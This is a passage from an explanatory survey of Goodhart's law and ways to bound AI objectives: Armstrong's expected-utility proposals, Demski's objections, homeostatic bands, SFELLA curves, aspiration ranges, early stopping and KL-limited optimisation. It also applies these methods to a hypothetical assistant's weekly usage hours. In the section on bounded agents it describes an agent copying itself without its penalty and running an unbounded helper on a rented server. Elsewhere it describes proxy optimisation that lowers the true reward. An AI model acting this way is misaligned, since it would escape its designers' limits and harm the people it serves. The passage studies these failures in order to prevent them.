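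Armstrong suggests several possibilities. The true goal may be complicated, in which case a learning system that favours simple explanations will give it too little probability or none. It may be harder to achieve than the alternatives, so the system puts its effort into goals that easily yield large numbers. He would rescale the candidate goals to prevent this, although every method of rescaling introduces some distortion. The true goal may also have diminishing returns. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less, in line with the logarithm of the turns already spent there, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares, even if the robot is nearly certain which one is right.

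The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Suppose it could reach a square worth 0.7 to the first goal and 0.5 to the second. It would choose that square over the left one, because the expected reward is 0.60 a turn rather than 0.50. If the square were instead worth 1.5 to the first goal and −0.1 to the second, the robot would still choose it over the left square, and would harm the second goal by doing so.

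#### A thousand things people might care about

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) contains Armstrong's most detailed example. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero and can only rise. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Spending has diminishing returns. Armstrong's figures fit a square root, so spending 200 on a variable raises it to about 14.

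An agent told to maximise only the five known variables puts 200 into each and nothing into the rest. If it instead maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, each unknown variable has a tenth of the weight of a known one. The known variables end up at about 8 and most of the unknown ones at about 0.8. Armstrong also makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they take far more resources to raise, and the agent leaves these barely above zero.

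He thinks this is better but still wrong, because human value is fragile and losing one important thing can ruin the rest. So he redefines the goal as the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. With only a few stiff variables, the agent raises everything else equally and gambles that none of the stiff ones matter. With 40 stiff variables, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one matters, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

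This agent is cautious because of its beliefs, without an added penalty. But its caution leaves the five things that people certainly care about at about 1 instead of 14, even when hardly any variables are stiff. This loss is worth accepting only if a world that lacks even one valued thing is nearly worthless. Armstrong allows for a softer version of the minimum for cases where it isn't.

#### Averaging or assuming the worst

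In July 2021 Armstrong compared averaging over the possible goals with a more conservative rule, which maximises the score under whichever goal rates the outcome lowest. He sorted variables into three kinds. Some are good to have more of, some are necessary, so that losing one cancels the value of all the good ones, and some are disastrous when they fall too low. If N variables might be necessary and n of them are, averaging treats the loss of one as an n/N chance of losing everything, while the conservative rule treats losing everything as certain.

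Compared with averaging, the worst-case rule can lead to absurd choices. If one variable in a trillion trillion is necessary, the rule forbids losing any of them. Once a possibly necessary variable is lost, an agent following the rule will sacrifice almost everything else for a minute chance of recovering it. Armstrong argues that any good reason to prefer the worst-case rule is also information that designers could include in the average.

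To fit a band of 5 to 15 weekly hours into this scheme, designers would enter both h − 5 and 15 − h, where h is weekly hours, as variables that may be disastrous when they fall too low. Armstrong's penalty for such a variable v is e^(−v), so the two penalties add up to 0.01 at 10 hours, 0.14 at 13, 1 at 15 and 148 at 20. The assistant is then nearly indifferent between values inside the band, and this indifference gave the band its advantage when users follow their own needs.

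This also supports his claim that rough probabilities are often good enough. If each extra hour also earns one point and the upper limit has a 10% chance of mattering, the assistant stops at 17.3 hours. At 1%, it stops at 19.6 hours, so a tenfold error moves the stopping point by only 2.3 hours. If the designers had left out the limit, the assistant would have continued for a full week.

### Where the distribution comes from

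Armstrong accepts that the method fails if a key variable is left out. An AI system whose goal mentions only GDP and human survival will give happiness no weight, whatever function of the two it maximises. The agent in the example with 1,005 variables started with a complete list of variables, and Armstrong names the lack of such a list as an important challenge. Another is that the agent might not know whether people want a variable they care about to be high or low.

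The damage from omitting a variable depends on how fragile the goal is. Suppose people care about one more variable that isn't on the list, so it stays at zero. This lowers the goal by about 1% if the goal is an average, but makes it zero whatever the agent does if the goal is a minimum. So the assumption that makes the agent most careful about the variables it knows of is also the one under which omitting a variable does the most damage.

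An agent can know that its proxy leaves something out and still not know when to stop optimising it. A commenter on the October 2019 post gave an example where the goal is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y cannot exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 increases the goal from 22 to 30. Raising x further uses up y, and at x = 20 the goal has fallen to 20. An agent that knew the form of the goal and that exactly one variable was missing still couldn't work out where to stop. If resources had been fully used from the start, it shouldn't have raised x at all, and if y had been worth less than x, it should have raised x all the way to 20.

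Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He took this back in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). His first objection is that a weighted average of somewhat wrong goals is itself a somewhat wrong goal. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation.

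Demski also argues that averaging gives only a weak incentive to compromise. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true goal and 0.3 to each of two rivals, and each goal scores plans from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0.55 on all three goals has an expected value of 0.55. A plan that scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on both rivals has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent chooses it even though the true goal is the most probable. Demski's first estimate is that a goal needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent takes it into account at all.

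Armstrong answered that this applies when the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If value collapses under every candidate goal when some key ingredient is missing, plans that sacrifice an ingredient score badly on all of them. Demski was reluctant to assume this. He found it more promising that plausible goals learned from the same data will mostly agree, though he didn't think this quite settled the matter. He also mentioned multiplying the goals' scores, each raised to the power of that goal's probability, instead of adding them. The second plan above would then score zero, but a foolish goal with a tiny probability could also reduce a plan's score to zero.

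A commenter defended averaging for cases where the designers have mistaken a correlate of the goal for its cause. If they measure happiness only by endorphins, a powerful system might fill the world with drugged rats. If they add a second measure that only a good life can raise, real happiness scores on both, since it also involves endorphins. Demski replied that two measures don't always have a joint solution. A system that assigns equal probability to paperclips and staples being the goal might find that an object serving as both is larger than either, and so make only paperclips or only staples.

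The third objection is that Bayesian guarantees usually assume the truth is among the hypotheses. Demski would rather ask for calibration, meaning that an agent learns to correct systematic errors in its estimates. If options it values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it should lower those estimates and prefer options it values at around 0.989. But an agent can't calibrate its estimates for extreme options it has rarely encountered. Armstrong replied that his research defines people's preferences by a process of construction, so the truth is among the hypotheses by definition. Demski wasn't convinced that people have an exact utility function to construct.

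Other commenters expected an uncertain agent to ask its overseers before doing anything on which the plausible goals disagree. Demski agreed that it would ask, but only while the answers were worth the effort of getting them. After that it would put all its effort into maximising whatever mixture of goals remained, and its best plans might be strange ones that score badly on some of those goals but well enough on the others to outweigh them.

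*AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, accepts Armstrong's principle but doubts that it is practical. Maximising over an ideal distribution of beliefs about goals would be optimal, but the initial distribution is difficult to specify and updating it is too hard to compute. Neth makes a similar point about decision theory in general. Anyone who obeys its axioms maximises some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict which one, so they don't protect against maximising the wrong one.

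These objections are strongest against a system that chooses among a vast number of strange plans. They are weaker against a designer choosing a number of weekly hours, who has few options and can often rule out the worst ones with a rough probability.

### Letting the distribution widen

Armstrong told a commenter that the 1,005-variable example doesn't deal with values that change over time. The natural extension is to let the distribution widen between measurements, so that the agent becomes less sure of an answer as that answer gets older. The calculations below use invented numbers.

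Suppose a test has just established that the proxy helps in the earlier case with c = 0.05, and that each month there is a 1% chance that the effect changes sign. Without new evidence, 2p − 1 shrinks by 2% a month.

| Months since the test | Probability that the proxy still helps | Best push | Expected value at the best push | Expected value if the push stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
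| 12 | 0.89 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 0.69 | 3.8 | 0.7 | −1.2 |

An assistant that never widens its distribution keeps pushing by 10, and after about 34 months it should expect to do more harm than good. One that does widen its distribution pushes less and less until the next test, then returns to full strength in whichever direction is now right.

Widening also changes how far the assistant should trust its users. Suppose that each user's best amount starts at 10 hours and moves half an hour up or down every month, and that users follow it with random errors of 1 hour. The best fraction of their deviation from 10 hours to leave is then

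k = 0.25t/(0.25t + 1)

after t months. In the first month k is 0.2, so the assistant should bring someone at 15 hours back to 11. After a year it should bring them only to 13.75, and after four years to 14.6. By then the expected loss is 0.9 points, against 7.7 for an assistant still using the first month's fraction and 12 for a fixed target. An agent that maximises expected value thus comes to leave people mostly alone without any rule telling it to, provided that it knows how well they follow their own needs.

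Uncertainty about the sign must also grow at the right rate. If the sign has a 3% chance of changing each month but the designers assume 1%, they will still be pushing by 6.2 after two years, when the best push is 2.3. Their expected value will already be −0.5 by then.

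## Ways to build limits into an objective, and how they fail

To maximise expected value, designers need a list of possible goals and an up-to-date probability for each. Designers who lack these can build limits into the objective or into how hard the system pursues it. Each method requires them to know something else in advance, and fails when they get it wrong.

### Penalising too much like too little

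A homeostatic objective, the kind modelled on living things, penalises an excess as well as a shortage. For the hypothetical assistant, with weekly hours h and a band from 5 to 15, the penalty could be

max(0, 5 − h, h − 15)²,

which is zero anywhere in the band, 4 at 17 hours and 25 at 20 hours. The squared distance from a setpoint, by contrast, gives a fixed target.

Squaring each need's distance from its band makes a system prioritize the need that is furthest outside. Two needs that are each 2 units outside their bands add 8 points to the penalty, while one need that is 4 units outside adds 16. Other people can exploit this by pushing a single variable far out of its band, which can draw most of the system's effort towards it. A badly chosen band has a similar effect, because a system that can never bring a variable into its band may keep sacrificing the others in the attempt.

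*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tested whether agents can learn such objectives. The agents move around a 5-by-5 grid, where they can eat and, in some versions, drink or collect gold. An agent loses points when its food or water falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one. But eating also earns points, so the agent still has a reason to eat when its food is between the two thresholds.

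Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, but only once per task because of the cost. He used random moves and hand-written rules as rough lower and upper limits for comparison. The table gives average scores on maps the agents had not seen in training. DQN was usually the best of the three algorithms, and the table uses the best of its three versions for each task.

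| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in its band | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in their bands | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, and collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect at eating without limit, but did about as badly as random moves once too much food counted against them. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. When Pihlakas trained and tested DQN on the same map, its best score for keeping food in its band improved only to −72.91.

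These averages combine penalties for too much and too little, and some of the agents probably starved. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one, and some agents trained with A2C, another of the three algorithms, got the same two scores. An agent that ate constantly would have had no time to drink, so equal penalties for both needs would be a strange coincidence. The simpler explanation is that these agents neither ate nor drank. If so, they failed to learn a band at all, which is a different fault from consuming too much.

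Pihlakas tested one small model once, so the results provide little evidence about current language models. They do show that writing down the right penalty is not enough, because a system also has to learn it. Averages can also hide failures to learn it. In some of his DQN experiments, the agent did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### A bounded agent with an unbounded helper

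Critics of bounded goals point out that an agent with limits could build a helper without them. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and its designers have added a small penalty for every action so that it will stop once it is nearly certain the job is done. The agent could copy its own code, delete the penalty and run the copy on a rented server. The copy would keep working to raise the probability of exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, perhaps by building a fortress around the bin. The original agent would get this small benefit while incurring almost no penalty.

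Defenders of homeostatic goals reply that no sensible agent would have only one goal. If the agent had several, the helper's fortress would set back the others by using resources or causing damage. Extra protection for the bin should also have diminishing returns, so eventually the agent would do better to work on something else. These replies succeed only if the helper's side effects fall on something the agent's objectives cover.

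A band alone doesn't remove the agent's incentive to build a helper, because there is always some chance of leaving the band. Suppose a user has a 0.1% chance of reaching 20 hours next month, where the penalty is 25. The expected penalty is 0.025, so the agent would gain from a helper that removed this risk if building it lowered the agent's score by only 0.01. If the designers told the agent to treat any expected penalty below 0.05 as zero, it would gain nothing from the helper. But when the expected penalty was above that level, an unbounded helper might still be the remedy that lowered the score least, so designers would also need rules about what the agent may build.

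Pihlakas plans to test part of this by having an agent choose between two ready-made types of helper, one aligned and one a runaway optimiser. The agent would have to learn to produce only the aligned type. This would measure whether an agent can recognise a bad helper, but not whether it would design one.

### Curves that stop a large gain from buying a large loss

An assistant that adds up its scores on several objectives can make up for a terrible result on one with an excellent result on another. A concave transform makes this harder. It is a curve that rises more and more slowly for gains and falls more and more steeply for losses. The system applies the curve to each objective's score, v, and then adds up the results. The simplest version is

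f(v) = −exp(−v).

Because it levels off just below zero, this curve gives almost no credit for large gains. SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion", keeps nearly the same curve for losses but uses a logarithm for gains:

- f(v) = ln(v + 1) when v is above zero;
- f(v) = 1 − exp(−v) otherwise.

Suppose a plan would raise the assistant's score for work done by 100 and lower its score for the user's sleep by 5, where zero means no change. Simple addition gives +95, so the assistant would go ahead. Under SFELLA, the gain is worth ln(101), or 4.6, and the loss is worth 1 − e⁵, or −147.4. The total is −142.8, so doing nothing would be better. The gain in work would have to be about 10⁶⁴ to make up for the lost sleep.

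The next table gives the gain on one objective that would exactly offset a loss on another.

| Loss | Gain needed under addition | Gain needed under SFELLA | Gain needed under −exp(−v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | No gain is enough |
| 2 | 2 | 594 | No gain is enough |
| 3 | 3 | about 190 million | No gain is enough |

With two objectives, −exp(−v) rules out any loss above ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the gain.

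This protection depends on the units. If the scores are in hours, a gain of 190 million hours elsewhere would be needed to offset a loss of 3 hours of sleep. If the same scores are in tens of hours, the loss becomes 0.3, and a gain of 0.42, or 4.2 hours, offsets it. SFELLA is meant for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3. Its designers suggest rescaling each objective to fit this range but did not do so in their tests.

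#### Tests with bottles and gold

SFELLA's designers compared it with a threshold rule, which first brings a safety score up to a set level and then considers performance. In one task, an agent delivers bottles along a row of squares. It can carry two at once, but then it risks dropping one, and dropped bottles break. Each bottle left on the ground takes 50 points off a separate score that the agent never sees.

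Both agents eventually did equally well, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes while learning. In some runs, the threshold agent stopped improving at deliveries after about 2,000 practice rounds and caught up only after about 4,000. The designers think its random exploratory moves made every way of finishing the task seem too dangerous. SFELLA lost its advantage when they rounded its scores to coarse steps, which supports their view that a smooth curve helps an agent learn.

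SFELLA did worse than the threshold rule in a box-pushing task. Its designers had also expected it to cope better when they changed the scale of the safety score. It did better in five of 16 such changes and worse in two, which is weak support for that expectation.

They also compared SFELLA with −exp(−v) on a map with food, drink and gold. When they made gold 16 times as valuable, the SFELLA agent collected about 413 more units over the last 5,000 steps and only slightly less food and drink. The −exp(−v) agent visited the gold most often when it was worth two to four times its original value. Above that, its visits declined because it already had so much gold that gaining more added almost nothing compared with the loss of food and drink. SFELLA is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants an agent to accept small losses in some objectives for large gains in another. The tests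 used tiny worlds with two or three objectives, so they don't establish how either curve would work for human wellbeing.

Neither curve sets an upper limit. If more weekly hours always count as a gain, SFELLA values each extra hour less than the last but never treats it as a loss. To keep hours between 5 and 15, designers have to score the distance from both edges, h − 5 and 15 − h, as in Armstrong's penalties for variables that may be disastrous when they fall too low. Moving a user from 13 hours to 10 then raises the score by 0.12 with −exp(−v) and by 0.29 with SFELLA. SFELLA therefore pulls users towards the middle more strongly and behaves more like a fixed target.

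#### When every objective has a veto

The steep penalty for losses lets any single objective block a plan. Suppose each plan has an independent 2% chance of badly hurting any given objective. With 10 objectives, about 18% of plans would badly hurt at least one, and with 100 objectives, about 87% would. If an agent has a long list of objectives, doing nothing may score better than any action. This is safe only if doing nothing is harmless, which it isn't when a user needs urgent help.

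An objective's veto is just as strong when the designers have measured the objective badly or somebody has learned to manipulate it, so it can also block good plans.

SFELLA's designers suggest that the agent ask a person when the curve rejects a plan that simple addition would accept and no other usable plan remains. The agent doesn't need to ask if both methods reject the plan. This limits the number of questions, but there could still be a great many with 100 objectives.

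### Accepting a range of expected outcomes

An aspiration-based agent doesn't look for the best plan. Its designers give it a range, and it may choose any plan π whose expected result falls inside:

e₁ ≤ E[M | π] ≤ e₂,

where M is the proxy. For example, suppose the range is 8 to 13 weekly hours, and the assistant has four plans with expected hours of 4, 9, 12 and 40. It can choose between the plans for 9 and 12 hours on other grounds, such as which one disrupts the user's week less. The range works as a band as long as those other grounds don't reward hours of use.

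The range applies to the expected value, which can fall within it even when every possible result is bad. Suppose wellbeing is highest at 10 hours and zero at 0 or 20. A plan with an even chance of 0 or 20 hours has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies the range even though wellbeing will be zero. Designers can prevent this by also limiting how widely the results may vary.

Researchers used two simulations to study when an agent should avoid the option it rates highest. In the first, an agent spends a household's budget. The household's utility is the sum of c·log(x) over all goods, where x is the amount bought and c is how much the household values that good. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to c, so an agent with wrong estimates of c will spend in the wrong proportions.

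In one case the true values of two goods are 3 and 6, but the agent estimates them as 0.2 and 1.2. It therefore spends 86% of the budget on the second good instead of the optimal 67%. In the model, the household loses as much utility as it would if its budget were cut by 11%. If the agent's estimates led it to spend only 1% on the first good, the loss would equal a 60% cut. If it left out the first good entirely, no budget would be large enough to compensate. Omitting a variable is therefore a serious problem for every design with limits, because designers can't set a band for a variable that nobody has listed.

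The researchers then generated many households and ranked 1,000 spending plans by estimated utility. When the estimates of c were typically wrong by a factor of about 3, higher-ranked plans were better on average all the way to the top. When the typical error was a factor of about 20, true utility rose until about the 950th plan from the bottom and then dropped sharply. In that case, always choosing the plan at the 95th percentile gave better results than choosing the top one.

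In the second simulation, an agent inferred a person's preferences from a slightly unreliable ranking of 20 examples, then rated 1,000 states. In about a quarter of the 100 runs, the state it rated highest was truly among the best 100, and in another quarter it was among the worst 200. The researchers point out that random choice would land among the worst 200 only a fifth of the time, but with so few runs the difference could easily be luck. The result for the best 100 is much stronger, since random choice would get there only 10% of the time.

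These simulations support aiming below the highest estimate when estimates are very poor, but they didn't include an aspiration-based agent or establish a range that is generally safe. Stopping at the 95th percentile helped when errors were large but would have lost utility when they were small, so designers need some idea of how wrong their estimates are.

### Stopping before the true objective falls

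Another approach keeps the proxy but stops optimising it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out when to stop if designers know roughly how far the proxy reward differs from the true one.

One method represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies together form a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction through it. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is measured by the angle θ between their directions. If the angle is zero, both rank all policies the same way.

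Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue straight, so it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After enough turns, it may be lowering the true reward.

Let φ be the angle between the current direction of movement and the proxy. The true reward cannot fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. The proxy rises more slowly as φ grows, so designers can tell from its rate of increase when to stop:

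(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector).

If the designers are sure that θ is at most 30 degrees, they should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum possible rate. With a limit of 10 degrees, they can continue until the rate falls to 17% of that maximum, and with a limit of 60 degrees, they must stop at 87%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds and reward functions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost reward that further training would have gained. The average loss ranged from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to about 44% in a world where the agent had to avoid a cliff.

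In a separate batch of random worlds, the average fall without the rule was only about 0.03, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The two figures use different measures, but they suggest that the rule often gives up a larger gain than the fall it prevents. The rule makes sense when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain, and Karwowski and colleagues likewise recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential.

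The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the designers assumed, and drift can increase the angle. Suppose the angle was at most 20 degrees when the designers measured it and could grow by 1 degree a month. After a year, they should assume it could be up to 32 degrees and stop when the proxy's rate falls to 53% of its maximum instead of 34%. Stopping also leaves the system with a fixed policy, which goes out of date.

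Karwowski and colleagues describe a way to lose less reward. Whenever the stopping condition is met, the designers consult a source of information about the true reward that takes more resources to use, correct the proxy and continue with a smaller angle. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy, but they assume that the corrections become perfect and the true reward stays the same.

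Later experiments on language models suggest the simpler rule of stopping training when a better measure peaks. In the main medical run by Yang and colleagues, stopping when the stronger judge's score peaked would have kept the gain that later training partly lost. Designers don't need to estimate θ to use this rule, but they need a judge whose errors differ from the proxy's. The formula from Aouad and colleagues can also help them set a limit beforehand, based on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

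### Limiting what the system can do

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies a softer limit on optimisation. An agent starts with a set of policies that are the best available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then chooses probabilities P for all policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives equal probability to each starting policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e raised to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward. When λ is zero the agent behaves as it did at the start, and when λ is very large it nearly always picks whichever starting policy has the highest proxy reward.

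An invented example illustrates Goldilocks' law, the paper's name for the fact that some amount of pressure is useful. There are 1,000 equally likely starting policies. Of these, 899 score 0 on both the proxy reward and the true reward, and another 100 score 1 on both. The last one has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10.

| Pressure, λ | Chance of the harmful policy | Average true reward |
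|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 12% | −0.61 |
| 5 | 58% | −5.4 |

The best pressure doubles the average true reward, but about twice that pressure makes the agent harmful. If drift later replaces four useless policies with harmful ones like the first, a pressure of 1.4 will give an average true reward of −0.30, compared with 0.05 for no pressure. Drift can therefore make a fixed limit on pressure outdated.

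The theorem doesn't specify how much the right pressure would improve on the starting level, or guarantee that a particular proxy will help at any pressure. Kwa and colleagues also warn, in their work on heavy tails, that an agent can sometimes reach a huge proxy reward with very little divergence.

The case for limiting capability rests on the paper's other main result, that a safe proxy for an unlimited agent would need an enormous amount of information. It would need at least D/p bits, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the near-worthless result of optimising an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5, the near-worthless level is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller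 than many photo files.

The paper assumes much more extreme values to get a prohibitive figure. In its example of a coding agent, describing a single safe outcome takes terabytes, and the designers need millions or billions of such outcomes in case some are unattainable. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets designers learn the value of whole groups of outcomes at once, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Human goals probably have more structure, so the bound is a reason for caution about very capable agents, not an estimate of how much information would be needed.

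Developers limit capability by keeping a trained model close to its earlier behaviour or by stopping its training early. Both methods also reduce the good the model can do. The paper mentions learning people's preferences while the model is in use as a possible way to lose less of that benefit, and calls the problem open.

### Fixed targets, real bands and limits on pressure

Only some of these designs let a variable move freely within a range, so not all of them benefit when users act on their own changing needs.

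| Design | What it amounts to | What designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from a setpoint | A fixed target | The best value |
| Penalty outside two thresholds | A real band, if nothing else rewards movement inside it | Which values are tolerable |
| SFELLA or −exp(−v) on a single quantity | Protection against losses, with no upper limit | A sensible scale for each objective |
| −exp(−v) on the distance from both edges | A target in the middle with a very weak pull | Where the edges are |
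| Aspiration range | A band for the average outcome | What each plan is likely to lead to |
| Stopping early | A limit on pressure, then a fixed policy | How far the proxy can differ from the goal |
| Staying close to earlier behaviour | A soft target at that behaviour | How much pressure is safe |

An assistant can combine a real band on hours with a limit on optimization pressure. The band protects users from extremes the designers thought of, and the limit slows the assistant's search for ways around the band.

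### Setting a band and revising it

The following procedure and its figures are suggestions for the hypothetical assistant, not a published method.

**Designers can base a band on the hours that people already tolerate.** They decide what counts as being badly off, for example regularly sleeping less than six hours. They then interview users who chose their own hours, grouped by those hours, such as 13 to 15 and 15 to 17. A group passes if none of 59 randomly chosen users in it is badly off, which gives 95% confidence that the group's true rate is below 5%. The band covers the unbroken run of groups that pass. The main practical advantage of a band is that designers don't need to estimate the best number of hours.

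Each band must be wider when an objective limits several variables. If 95% of contented users fall inside each of 20 independent bands, only 36% fall inside all 20, so the assistant would correct most of them on at least one variable. Each band must include about 99.7% of contented users for the assistant to leave 95% of them alone.

**Moving an edge only on audit results.** Once the assistant brings everyone above 15 hours back to 15, the designers can no longer see how people fare at 17. They can find out by letting a random half of the users who reach 15 hours continue up to 17, with their agreement, and then auditing both halves. If the half allowed up to 17 is no worse off, the designers can move the edge there. Otherwise, they should keep it at 15 and test whether 13 would be better. Higher usage or better ratings don't justify widening the band, because they may be the proxies that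 have gone wrong.

A rise in the share of users whom the assistant corrects can warn designers that the band is out of date. Suppose everyone's best amount starts at 10 hours and rises by 0.1 hours a month, and users follow it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 hour. Almost nobody tries to exceed the 15-hour limit at first, but about 2% do by month 30, 16% by month 40 and half by month 50. The same rise could come from growing dependence on the assistant, in which case widening the band would do harm. The designers can find out which it is only by auditing the people the assistant corrects.

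**Set a review date in advance.** If the best amount starts m hours from the nearest edge and moves up or down by about σ hours a month, its likely range after t months is roughly 2σ√t in either direction. This reaches the edge after

t = (m/2σ)² months.

With a margin of 5 hours and random monthly steps of half an hour, the designers have 25 months. With a margin of 2.5 hours they have about six, since halving the margin divides the time by four. A steady trend of 0.1 hours a month would take 50 months to cross the 5-hour margin, but a trend of 0.5 hours a month would take 10. The designers should therefore schedule the review for the earliest date at which any plausible kind of drift could cross the margin.

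Scheduled reviews don't protect against sudden jumps, so the designers should also hold a review after any major change to the product, or when the share of corrections doubles. If a review is late, the safest course is probably to keep the band but have a person check each correction. Removing the band would leave users who have jumped to extreme hours unprotected, while enforcing it automatically would rely on a guess that may be out of date.

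**Designers can look for variables that have no band.** An assistant that keeps hours, sleep and spending within their limits may still damage something that nobody measures, such as a user's confidence in their own judgement. Interviewers can ask users what has become worse since the last review, and designers can add a band for any answer that keeps coming up. Until then, they can limit how quickly the assistant changes anything about a user's week. This slows damage to variables they have missed, but it slows improvements equally, and it keeps users closer to their present routine even when their needs have changed.
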